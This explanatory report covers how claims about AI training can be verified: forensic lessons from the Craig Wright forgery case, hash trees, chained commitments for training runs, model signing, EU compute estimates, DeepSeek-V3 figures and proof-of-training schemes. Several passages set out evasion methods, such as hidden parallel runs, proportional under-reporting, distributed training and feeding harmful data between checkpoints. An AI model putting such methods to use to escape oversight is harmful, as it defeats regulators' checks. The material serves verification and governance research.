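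In an appendix, the High Court of England and Wales' *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), the judge accepted that the image began as a genuine copy of a computer last shut down in July 2007. In September 2023 Wright connected a version of that copy to another machine, set the clock to 31 October 2007, and added, changed and deleted files. The false clock disguised the most obvious dates, but other traces survived. The original computer ran Windows XP, which doesn't keep transaction logs, but the image contained such logs, with extensive records of editing on 17 September 2023. Windows also stores an identifier for the user account behind each file. More than 165,000 files carried the identifier from the original computer, while 71 of Wright's documents, including every one that supported his claim, carried a different identifier.

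Madden then recovered a deleted draft of the image from the same USB drive. The draft matched 99.5 per cent of the final version. One document in the draft contained the words "the original Bitcoin White Paper", which had become "the proposed Timecoin system" in the version Wright gave the court. Another had cited a paper from 2016, and Wright had replaced the year with a question mark.

Wright blamed a hacker. The judge didn't believe him and found all 47 of COPA's forgery allegations proved.

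Madden could find much of this only because the judge had ordered Wright to hand over an image of the whole USB drive. Wright had earlier refused to let COPA inspect his devices or to supply even basic chain-of-custody information. He supplied that information only after Madden's first report, and then suggested for the first time that many unnamed people had handled his documents. His replacement documents were nearly all in formats with little or no internal metadata, such as plain text, and COPA argued that he chose those formats because they gave an examiner less evidence. A training log is usually plain text too, so an examiner would depend heavily on other data from the machine that held it.

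If Wright had hashed the forged image on 20 September 2023, every later copy would have matched, so the hash wouldn't have exposed the forgery. A hash lodged with an outsider in October 2007 could have exposed it, since nobody could have made the 2023 edits match. Wright seemed to understand the value of outside records. In 2019 he promised to prove his claim with bank statements, which banks must keep for years. "So I can't fundamentally change them," he said. He then circulated screenshots of bank records that the judge found he had forged, which shows why a third party's record is much more convincing when it comes directly from the third party.

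Wright also never gave cryptographic proof that he was Satoshi. Each early Bitcoin block is tied to a secret key. Satoshi could have signed a new message with the key to block 9, put the signature on a USB stick and let someone check it on their own computer. The experts on both sides agreed that this was simple and wouldn't have endangered the key. Wright instead held private demonstrations, mostly on his own laptop, where a short program could have displayed "true" for any signature. Gavin Andresen, an early Bitcoin developer, wanted to do the check on his own laptop, but Wright refused, and an assistant bought a new one. That session was open to tampering through the internet connection, and COPA's cryptography expert, Sarah Meiklejohn, testified that she could think of "literally hundreds of people" able to compromise the router within minutes.

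In May 2016 Wright published a signature on his blog. Readers found within hours that he had copied it from a public Bitcoin transaction from 2009. He later said he had destroyed the drive that held the keys, and the judge inferred that he had never had them.

Wright's one good argument was that a signature shows only that someone holds a key. Likewise, a developer's signature on model weights shows that the holder of its key vouched for the weights, but not how the developer trained them.

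### Hash trees and public logs

A hash tree lets a developer commit to a billion documents and later prove something about one of them without revealing the whole collection, which a single hash of the collection would require. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value remains. It publishes only this value, called the root.

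Suppose a dataset has four documents whose hashes are 12, 47, 61 and 80. Real hashes are far too long for hand calculation, so let the rule for combining a left value $L$ with a right value $R$ be the remainder when $3L + 5R$ is divided by 101:

$$(12, 47) \to 69 \qquad (61, 80) \to 78 \qquad (69, 78) \to 92$$

The developer publishes 92. Two years later it wants to prove that the third document was in the dataset, so it gives a judge's expert that document and two numbers, 80 and 69. The expert hashes the document and gets 61, combines 61 with 80 to get 78, and combines 69 with 78 to get 92, which matches the published number. If someone had changed a comma so that the document hashed to 62, the same steps would end at 6. The expert never sees the other three documents. With this toy rule anyone could invent a false document that fits, but nobody knows how to do that with a modern hash function.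 For a billion documents the proof needs about thirty hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

Because the four hashes are in increasing order, the developer can also prove that a document is absent. A document with hash 55 would have to sit between 47 and 61, so the developer proves that those two are neighbours in the tree. This works only if somebody has checked that the entire list is in order. It also rules out only exact copies. If a publisher's article went in with different spacing, the proof would correctly show that the publisher's version is absent, even though the article was in the training data.

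Public logs use the same arithmetic, with entries in order of arrival. If a log has four entries with root 92, and four more arrive with root 20, the new root is the remainder of $3 \times 92 + 5 \times 20 = 376$, which is 73. Anyone who wrote down 92 needs only the number 20 to check that the old entries are still there, unaltered. Such a log is called append-only because its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without failing this check. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

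A fixed order is useful in itself. Madden exposed backdated entries in Wright's accounting records by listing them in the order they were added to the database.

An entry's timestamp proves that the file existed by that time. To prove that a file is no older than a certain date, its maker has to include something nobody could have known before then. The first Bitcoin block, for example, contains a headline from *The Times* of 3 January 2009. A developer could similarly derive a training run's seed from a random number that a public service released that morning.

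### A chain for a training run

Christian Berghoff, of Germany's federal office for information security, worked out much of the design for neural networks in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). In Berghoff's design, a single hash tree contains the hashes of the training data, the order in which the run used the data, the training method and its seeds, the starting weights and the later checkpoints. The developer signs the root and can later open one part of the tree for a verifier while keeping the rest secret.

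Berghoff's design doesn't require the developer to publish anything during the run, so a developer could rewrite the record until the day it signs. Lodging a commitment at each stage prevents this. The table adds these commitments to the design, along with the raw data at the start of the chain and the deployed copy at the end.

| Link | What the developer hashes | Who signs | When and where the developer lodges the commitment |
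|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Each file as it arrived, with its source and date | The collection team, and the supplier if there is one | On arrival, in a public log; the supplier keeps a copy |
| Filtered data | Each document kept, each one removed, and the filtering code | The engineer who ran the filter | Before training, in the public log |
| Order of batches | The list of document numbers in order of use | The head of the run | Before the first step, in the log and with an outside auditor |
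| Code and seed | Code, settings, software versions, seed and starting model weights | The head of the run and a second engineer | Before the first step, in the log and with the auditor |
| Checkpoints | Model weights, step number, training log so far, and the previous checkpoint's hash | The training system, with its own key | Within minutes of each save, in the log and with the regulator |
| Final model weights | The finished files and the roots of all earlier links | A company officer | Before evaluation or release, in the log and with regulator and evaluators |
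| Deployed copy | The exact files that the servers load | The operations team | At every update, in the log and with evaluators |

The log and the outsiders receive only hashes, so the developer's secrets stay private. The developer must keep the files, because nobody can check a hash against a file that no longer exists. Different people sign so that falsifying the record would take several people working together, and a court can call a witness for each link in the chain.

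A developer that claims to have filtered out pirated books can support that claim better if it keeps the removed documents on record. It can then show that the kept and removed documents together make up the raw data, and that running the recorded code on the raw data produces the same split.

After training, developers often round the numbers in a model to fewer digits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The rounded file has a different hash, even though it is in an ordinary sense the same model. The developer therefore also has to record the program that did the rounding, so that a verifier can repeat the process and compare the result.

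This record would have helped the developer in the publisher's lawsuit explain the nine-hour gap in its log. If the system had lodged the last checkpoint's hash before the power fault, and the file it loaded afterwards had the same hash, the jury would know that nobody had altered the saved model weights during the gap. The hash would serve the same purpose as the sealed bags in Mitchell's case. It would not show whether the steps between two checkpoints really turn one into the other, which a verifier can settle only by re-execution or a mathematical proof.

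### What developers sign today

Existing tools cover the end of this chain. Meiklejohn, who testified for COPA, has also worked on signatures for AI models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people who download a model must take its description at face value. Attackers have uploaded malware under names that resemble those of well-known organisations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A thief could use such a token to replace someone else's model.

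The remedy comes from ordinary software. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Engineers then built public logs of these certificates. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which reached victims through a software supplier, others built Sigstore on the same principle. A developer proves control of an existing online account, receives a certificate for a temporary signing key, signs the file, and leaves a record in a public log. Developers no longer have to guard a permanent key, which was a large part of the trouble with earlier schemes.

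Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore to models and released the tool as open-source software. Anyone who downloads a signed model can check that it is the version everyone else gets, and the publisher can watch Sigstore's log for signatures it didn't make. They also propose that developers commit to training data with hash trees, so they can later prove whether a particular item is in the committed set.

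Hugging Face's older signing option lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2 per cent of models on the site used it. Python's main package library also saw little use of signatures and dropped them, partly because users couldn't verify many of them. Signatures are common in Java's main library because it requires them. Model signing will probably stay rare until the large sites or regulators require it.

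Even if every developer signed its models, the signatures would cover only the final model weights and the copies people download. They wouldn't document the training data or the training run, and customers who use a model through a company's website never receive a file to check.

### False claims with matching hashes

Each check in a chain compares a file with an earlier record, but the first record has no earlier one to be compared with. A developer that leaves pirated books out of the first record will therefore pass every later check. Berghoff says his tree can show which data a developer used but not whether the data were sound. Outsiders can test the first record only if they hold records of their own, as when a supplier compares its delivery notes with the developer's list.

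Later entries can also be false when they are made. Berghoff describes an attacker who records a normal number of steps between two checkpoints but runs many more and feeds in large amounts of harmful data. The hashes match because the attacker hashed the false number, so only someone who repeats that stretch of training will notice.

A developer could also lodge commitments to twenty different datasets and, if later sued, open only the one that helps its case. Requiring the developer to number its commitments and lodge them all under one name guards against this, because a court can then ask about the other nineteen.

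The hardest case is a parallel run that the developer never records. Suppose it trains a model on pirated books off the record, has that model write ten million new documents, and enters those as raw data for a second model. The second model's chain would pass inspection, because its starting weights really are random, which anyone can confirm by regenerating them from the seed, and every document has a hash, a date and a signature. But its record doesn't mention the books, and its compute total omits the first run. An investigator would have to look for the first run outside the chain, through chip rental records, electricity bills and interviews with the people who worked on it.

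## How can a regulator check a claim about compute?

Rental records and electricity bills can expose a hidden run because someone other than the developer keeps them. They can also help a regulator check a run that the developer has declared. To do that, the regulator first has to know how the developer arrived at its compute figure and what the figure includes.

### Two formulas

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the chips:

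$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, and $L$ is the time they ran, in seconds. $H$ is the theoretical peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. $U$ is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

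Utilisation stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other's results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models.

The other formula starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, on which the developer trained the model. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so the total is about six FLOP per parameter for each token.

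The Commission offers this formula for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines $P$ as the total number of parameters. Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which splits most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The formula also omits some extra computation that long texts require, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$.

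Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must document their assumptions. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

### What goes into the total

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including every phase that changes the parameters, such as fine-tuning. A provider that builds a model by merging others also counts the compute used to train those models. Compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model) counts too, even if the provider discarded some of the text.

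The provider need not count:

- exploratory research and failed experiments, if only the staff learned something from them;
- evaluations and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- the training of a parent model, or teacher, whose abilities the developer distils into the new model;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers;
- calculations repeated only to save memory;
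- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The last exemption exists because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text, but it also lets a developer lower its official total by publishing its synthetic data. The exemption for teacher models could also cover the hidden run on pirated books. If training a second model on the first one's output counts as distillation, the developer may be allowed to leave the hidden run out of the second model's total and add only the compute used to generate the documents.

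Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to find synthetic text in a dataset and guess which model wrote it. They acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble suggests including it, and the Commission followed the preamble. Discarded samples are even harder to audit because they don't appear in the final dataset.

### A run near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission's own examples put the H100's peak speed at 989 TFLOP/s, or $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. At full speed the chips would perform

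$$10^4 \times 2.592 \times 10^6 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 2.56 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If utilisation averaged 40 per cent, the run took $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The presumption doesn't apply below about 39 per cent; at 35 per cent, for example, the run took $0.90 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An inspector could count the chips and check how long the run lasted, but the legal result would still depend on the average utilisation, which only the developer's monitoring software recorded.

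The 30 per cent margin makes under-reporting harder to police. A provider that reports $0.90 \times 10^{25}$ in good faith may have used anything from 0.63 to $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. For any estimate between about 0.77 and $1.43 \times 10^{25}$, the true figure could be on either side of the $10^{25}$ threshold. Within that range, a regulator who suspects that a figure is too low would have trouble proving wrongdoing unless the provider's documented assumptions were implausible.

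Synthetic data can also determine whether the total exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose utilisation was 35 per cent, and the developer had earlier used a model with 100 billion parameters to generate six trillion tokens of private text, of which it kept a tenth. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so this took $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and raises the total from $0.90 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$. A developer that counted only the compute used to generate the text it kept would report $0.91 \times 10^{25}$.

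### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full figures for its V3 model. DeepSeek (2024) reported that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Later phases brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

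The formula based on the model gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about a third of the EU threshold. Someone who read the Commission's definition of $P$ literally and put in all 671 billion parameters would get $6.0 \times 10^{25}$, six times the threshold. The guidelines restrict the formula to dense models, so this would be a mistake, but it is an easy one to make.

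In the other formula, 2.664 million hours is $9.59 \times 10^{9}$ chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market in which Nvidia slowed the links between chips, according to heise's *DeepSeek*. Its peak speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is the same as the H100's, 989 TFLOP/s. At full speed the chips would have performed $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the usual range of utilisation gives an estimate between $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ and $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The first estimate falls well within that range, and the two match if utilisation was 35 per cent.

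DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, however, which the chip handles faster. The implied utilisation therefore depends on which peak speed one chooses:

| Peak speed per chip | FLOP at full speed | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | $0.95 \times 10^{25}$ | 35% |
| 1,500 TFLOP/s (8-bit, slower version of the chip) | $1.44 \times 10^{25}$ | 23% |
| 1,980 TFLOP/s (8-bit, faster version) | $1.90 \times 10^{25}$ | 17% |

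The research organisation Epoch AI made the middle calculation in early 2025, when many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, and found no evidence that it had. If anything, Epoch thought the run had been rather expensive for a model of this design. It attributed the low utilisation to the heavy traffic between chips that a mixture-of-experts model causes.

The match supports only the conclusion that this many chips could have done this much work in this time. Outsiders can also confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in the model's configuration file and found about 653 billion parameters in the expert groups alone, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. Nobody can count the training tokens that way, so that figure rests on DeepSeek's word, as do the chip-hours.

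DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that its figures exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments, which the Commission would mostly allow. It is less clear how the figures treat synthetic data. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher in the last phase of training V3. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to train the teacher would not count, but the compute used to generate any private text for V3 would, and DeepSeek's cost table has no separate entry for it.

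The public dispute was about money. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. Many readers took this for the cost of developing the model. According to TechSpot, the market intelligence firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation, Hopper. It also estimated that they had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and $944 million on operating costs.

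In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-class chips, according to a leaked transcript summarised in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, written for a Chinese business newspaper, 李 and 温 (2026) reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed that the transcript was genuine. Liang's figure is hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's, because SemiAnalysis included chips that the hedge fund used for trading, and "equivalent" presumably discounts weaker models such as the H20. Liang also had some reason to stress how little hardware DeepSeek had, since he was explaining to investors why it trailed its American rivals.

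None of this contradicts the compute figure for V3. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply 2.788 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days, so DeepSeek may well have had the means for a much larger run. But a regulator can't tell from the size of the fleet whether DeepSeek carried one out.

### Asking the provider twice

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. In 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, they found an average gap of 1.4-fold, with a spread of 0.68. They regard this as good agreement, and for most purposes it is, because training runs differ in size by many factors of ten.

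Near the threshold, a 1.4-fold gap between the two methods can put their estimates on opposite sides of it. One method might give $0.85 \times 10^{25}$ and the other $1.19 \times 10^{25}$. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two, which here is $0.99 \times 10^{25}$, just below the threshold. The ordinary average is $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, just above it. The harmonic mean of two different positive numbers is always lower than their ordinary average, so the suggestion slightly favours the provider.

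There is also a problem with treating the two formulas as separate checks. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by counting how many tokens the system processes per second, which is how Erben and colleagues define it too. If the system processes $r$ tokens per second, each needing $6P$ FLOP, then

$$U = \frac{6 \cdot P \cdot r}{N \cdot H} \quad\text{and so}\quad N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U = 6 \cdot P \cdot r \cdot L = 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

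because $r \cdot L$ is simply the number of tokens. The chips have dropped out, and the two estimates agree whatever the provider writes down for $N$. A second estimate is therefore informative only if the provider measures utilisation some other way, for instance with counters inside the chips, or if the regulator ignores the reported utilisation and asks whether the implied one is plausible, as in the DeepSeek calculation.

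A developer can still pass a check that compares compute estimates based on tokens and chip-hours by understating both figures in the same proportion. If a run used $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP but the developer reports only 60 per cent of the tokens and 60 per cent of the chip-hours, both formulas give $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the implied utilisation is the same as with honest figures. Erben and colleagues admit that comparing a provider's own numbers would not detect fraudulent reporting. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which would catch only a very careless provider.

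Dual reporting is still worth having. It takes providers almost no extra effort, since they track this spending closely anyway, and it catches honest mistakes such as using the wrong $P$. It also commits them to more details, each of which an employee or an outside record might later contradict.

### Records that other people keep

American courts generally don't let a party bolster a witness merely by showing that she told the same story before. Repeating a false story doesn't make it true, and a provider's second estimate can likewise repeat a falsehood in its first. Corroboration is much stronger when it comes from someone who made the record for another purpose and has no stake in the outcome.

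When a developer rents its chips, a regulator can check its compute claim against the cloud company's billing records. Both sides have a financial reason to catch errors, since the cloud company wants to charge for every hour used and the developer doesn't want to pay for more. Courts admit business records as an exception to the hearsay rule for much the same reason. As with Craig Wright's bank records, though, the regulator should get the invoice directly from the company that issued it.

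Erben and colleagues think cloud companies could provide evidence of what type of work a customer is doing and how much. The type is often apparent from the hardware. A customer that rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for a couple of months is very likely training a large model. The number of chip-hours rented sets an upper limit on the amount of work, and data on the traffic between chips would narrow the estimate further.

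An upper limit on utilisation matters because it helps a regulator check claims that a run stayed below a compute threshold, which are the difficult kind. If utilisation hardly ever exceeds 60 per cent, a run on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic needs at least 4.7 million chip-hours to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. A regulator who knew that a developer had rented 3 million hours in all, and had no other chips, could accept a claim that the run was below that threshold without asking about utilisation. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed and cuts the minimum to about 2.3 million hours, so the regulator would also need to know which format the developer used. The invented run above took 7.2 million hours, which is too many to clear in this way.

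The condition "had no other chips" is the weak part. A developer can split its work among several cloud companies, and each will truthfully report only its own share. Some developers own their data centres, so they have no cloud invoices. Google both sells cloud computing and trains Gemini, so it has an interest in what its cloud records show. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission authority to demand customer data from cloud companies. They suggest that the developer voluntarily ask its cloud company to send the records as proof of compliance. An honest developer would have little reason to refuse, apart from confidentiality, and a refusal might help the regulator decide where to investigate next.

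Electricity companies have even less interest in the outcome, and a regulator could estimate chip-hours from their meter readings. If each of the 10,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, together they use about 10 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. If the meter shows 15, the developer has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as customers' work running in the same building. Energy records could reveal several thousand undeclared chips, but they are much too coarse to distinguish 35 per cent utilisation from 40.

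The more independent record-keepers tend to know less about the training run. The electricity company is the most independent but knows only how much power a building drew. The cloud company knows which customer had which chips, but it may be the developer's business partner. Only the developer normally knows the utilisation, unless the chips record a signed count of their work.

A published model's weights can provide some evidence of the hardware used to train it. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, describes a way to infer the type of chip from the final weights. Traces of a model's random starting values survive training, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip had. The inferred chip type matched the developer's public statement for all 24 models that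 had one. The method also linked six recent models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

This checks $H$ in a compute claim. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the peak speed of a Hopper chip, so a provider that used Blackwell chips but reported Hopper could understate its total by more than half. But the fingerprint shows only which chip created the starting values, and Unemployment Labs calls anything beyond that an inference. The method also can't tell an H800 from an H100. Unemployment Labs' estimate that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips is mostly not independent confirmation of the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, because the calculation uses DeepSeek's own token count.

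A regulator could also estimate compute by testing the model's abilities. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, and models that predict text better tend to have higher average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The regulator can therefore work back from a model's average score to a rough compute figure without any confidential data. Erben and colleagues propose this method for spot checks and for picking out models that do suspiciously well for their reported compute.

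Checking a model's reported compute against its benchmark scores can go wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored significantly worse, which was one reason people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better design, and perhaps better data. The check would therefore have flagged DeepSeek, even though its figures seem sound. Because training methods keep improving, a high score achieved with little compute gives a regulator good reason to ask questions but is weak grounds for a fine.

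### Runs that nobody declares

A developer may also report nothing. The regulator then has no figure to check and must first find out who could have carried out a large run.

One approach is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. The companies would have to establish who is behind any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, and report some of these customers. A 2023 US executive order, which lapsed in January 2025, required a basic version of this for foreign customers training highly capable models. A European scheme would face the same obstacle as billing records, because most of the data centres are outside Europe.

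A regulator could also map the clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which developers train models. Few organisations own big clusters, and many announce them. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Regulators could add reports from chip sellers, satellite images and data on power use. They could then use the map to decide which organisations to ask about training. The map alone wouldn't confirm a training run, because it shows only capacity and the owner may be using the chips to serve customers.

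The same US order set the reporting threshold for clusters at a peak of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP in under three days. The 10,000 chips in the invented run would have been a tenth of the reportable size. A register built for the EU threshold would have to include much smaller clusters, of which there are many more.

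Even a low reporting limit might not be enough if developers could spread a training run over many small sites. Engineers have traditionally kept the chips close together because they exchange so much data, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send compressed updates. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a well-funded developer trying to evade a strict international treaty with these methods. Rahman concluded that the developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small for any proposed register. At $10^{25}$ FLOP and ordinary broadband speeds, the hardware would cost about three times as much as for a normal run, and this multiple rises steeply for larger runs.

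The simulated runs are far larger than any published run of this type. The largest published one used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and Rahman drew the main efficiency estimates from experiments on much smaller models. He considers the basic finding robust but the exact numbers uncertain, especially above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Some of his assumptions also favor the evader, such as an ample supply of fresh training data and a willingness to keep training for up to two years, during which any employee might reveal the evasion.

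Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because the traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. He has more confidence in a registry that tracks individual chips from sale to disposal. A developer who spreads out a run to evade detection makes it less efficient and needs more chips in total, and a registry of chips is harder to avoid than a registry of buildings. He would combine the chip registry with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary financial investigation.

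This kind of evasion seems unlikely under the EU's present rules. Rahman himself calls the extra cost unattractive today, and a provider would be paying it to avoid evaluations and incident reports rather than a ban. The provider would also have to put the model on the European market to earn money from it there. The AI Office would then see a capable new model that it hadn't been notified about, and it could use Article 91 to ask which chips had trained it.

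## Can a developer prove which process produced a model?

A developer could truthfully tell the AI Office which chips trained a model and still misdescribe what the chips did. A chain of custody doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show that training on the stated data turns one checkpoint into the next. A verifier can test that by re-execution, which means repeating part of the computation and checking whether the result matches the recorded one. A developer that wants to keep its data and model weights secret would need to provide a mathematical proof instead.

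### Replaying parts of a run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, for example after a theft. A thief has the final model weights but not the path that led to them, so the scheme uses the path as evidence. During training, the prover:

1. saves the model weights every $k$ steps;
2. records, for every step, which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size;
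3. encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.

The verifier first checks the starting model weights. They must look like random draws from the distribution that the prover named, or come with a proof of their own. The verifier then measures how far the model weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. For each pass through the data, it picks the few largest moves, loads the checkpoint before each one, and repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings. It accepts a segment if its own result $W'_{t+k}$ is close enough to the recorded checkpoint $W_{t+k}$:

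$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier concentrates on large changes to the weights because honest training mostly makes small ones, while a forger has to jump at some point from an invented path to the stolen model weights.

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image classifiers. When they repeated single steps, the result differed from the original by about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the smaller classifier's entire run with the same starting values and data order, the difference grew to about 95 per cent of that distance, so a verifier had to check the run segment by segment.

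They also argued, wrongly, that faking a path would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work in which researchers produced false proofs with little computation by exploiting the prover's freedom to choose the starting values and the data. It lists resistance to forgery and scaling the method to large models as open problems.

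A regulator needs a stronger guarantee than the 2021 scheme was designed to give. That scheme was meant to stop a thief who doesn't know the real training path and wants to spend less than the cost of training. A developer hiding its use of pirated books knows the path and might spend twice the cost of training to conceal it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore requires that the verifier accept only the original record of the run, even from a prover who knows that record and will spend more than the original run cost to fake another.

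### A seed made from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this question into two conditions. The developer must be unable to find a second dataset that would lead to the same model weights, and the checkpoints must come from training on the dataset the developer reports. They called a scheme that meets both conditions a "proof of training data". In their version, the developer gives the verifier a full transcript of the run: the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

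To meet the first condition, the developer computes the run's random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins the hashes end to end, and $r$ is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A public program turns the seed $s$ into the starting model weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes a comma in one document, the seed and the whole order change, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. The developer also can't design documents that push the model in a chosen direction, because it must fix them all before it knows what state the model will be in when it trains on them.

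For the second condition, Choi and colleagues used a quirk of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades over the following segments. They measured this for a document $d$ at a checkpoint $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L(d, W)$ is the model's error on the document and $\bar{L}(W)$ is its average error on documents held back from training. Suppose the average error is 3.20 at checkpoints 6 and 7, while the error on one document falls from 3.21 to 3.12. Then $M$ rises from −0.01 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on the document between those checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over a sample from each segment. If the transcript is honest, the rise should be largest where the transcript places those documents.

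For this test, the verifier only has to run the model, not train it. Choi and colleagues estimate that testing a sample of 1 per cent of the data takes 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. Their main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models and fainter near the end of training.

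They then made false transcripts. One joined the start of one run to the end of another. At the join, the model weights jumped abruptly, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments. Another contained checkpoints made by averaging two real ones, and these lacked the usual pattern of memorization. The test also flagged segments in which the model had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the stated data.

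Added data was much harder to find, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added computer code to one segment, amounting to 5 per cent of its data, the memory test didn't detect it. Re-executing that segment exposed the addition, but a verifier would first have to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it trains.

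### How many segments to replay

Suppose a share $f$ of a run's segments is false and the verifier replays $k$ segments at random. The chance that all $k$ are honest is $(1-f)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

With $f$ = 1 per cent and $k$ = 300, this is about 95 per cent. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so sampling suits large runs. In a run of 30,000 segments, replaying 300 takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

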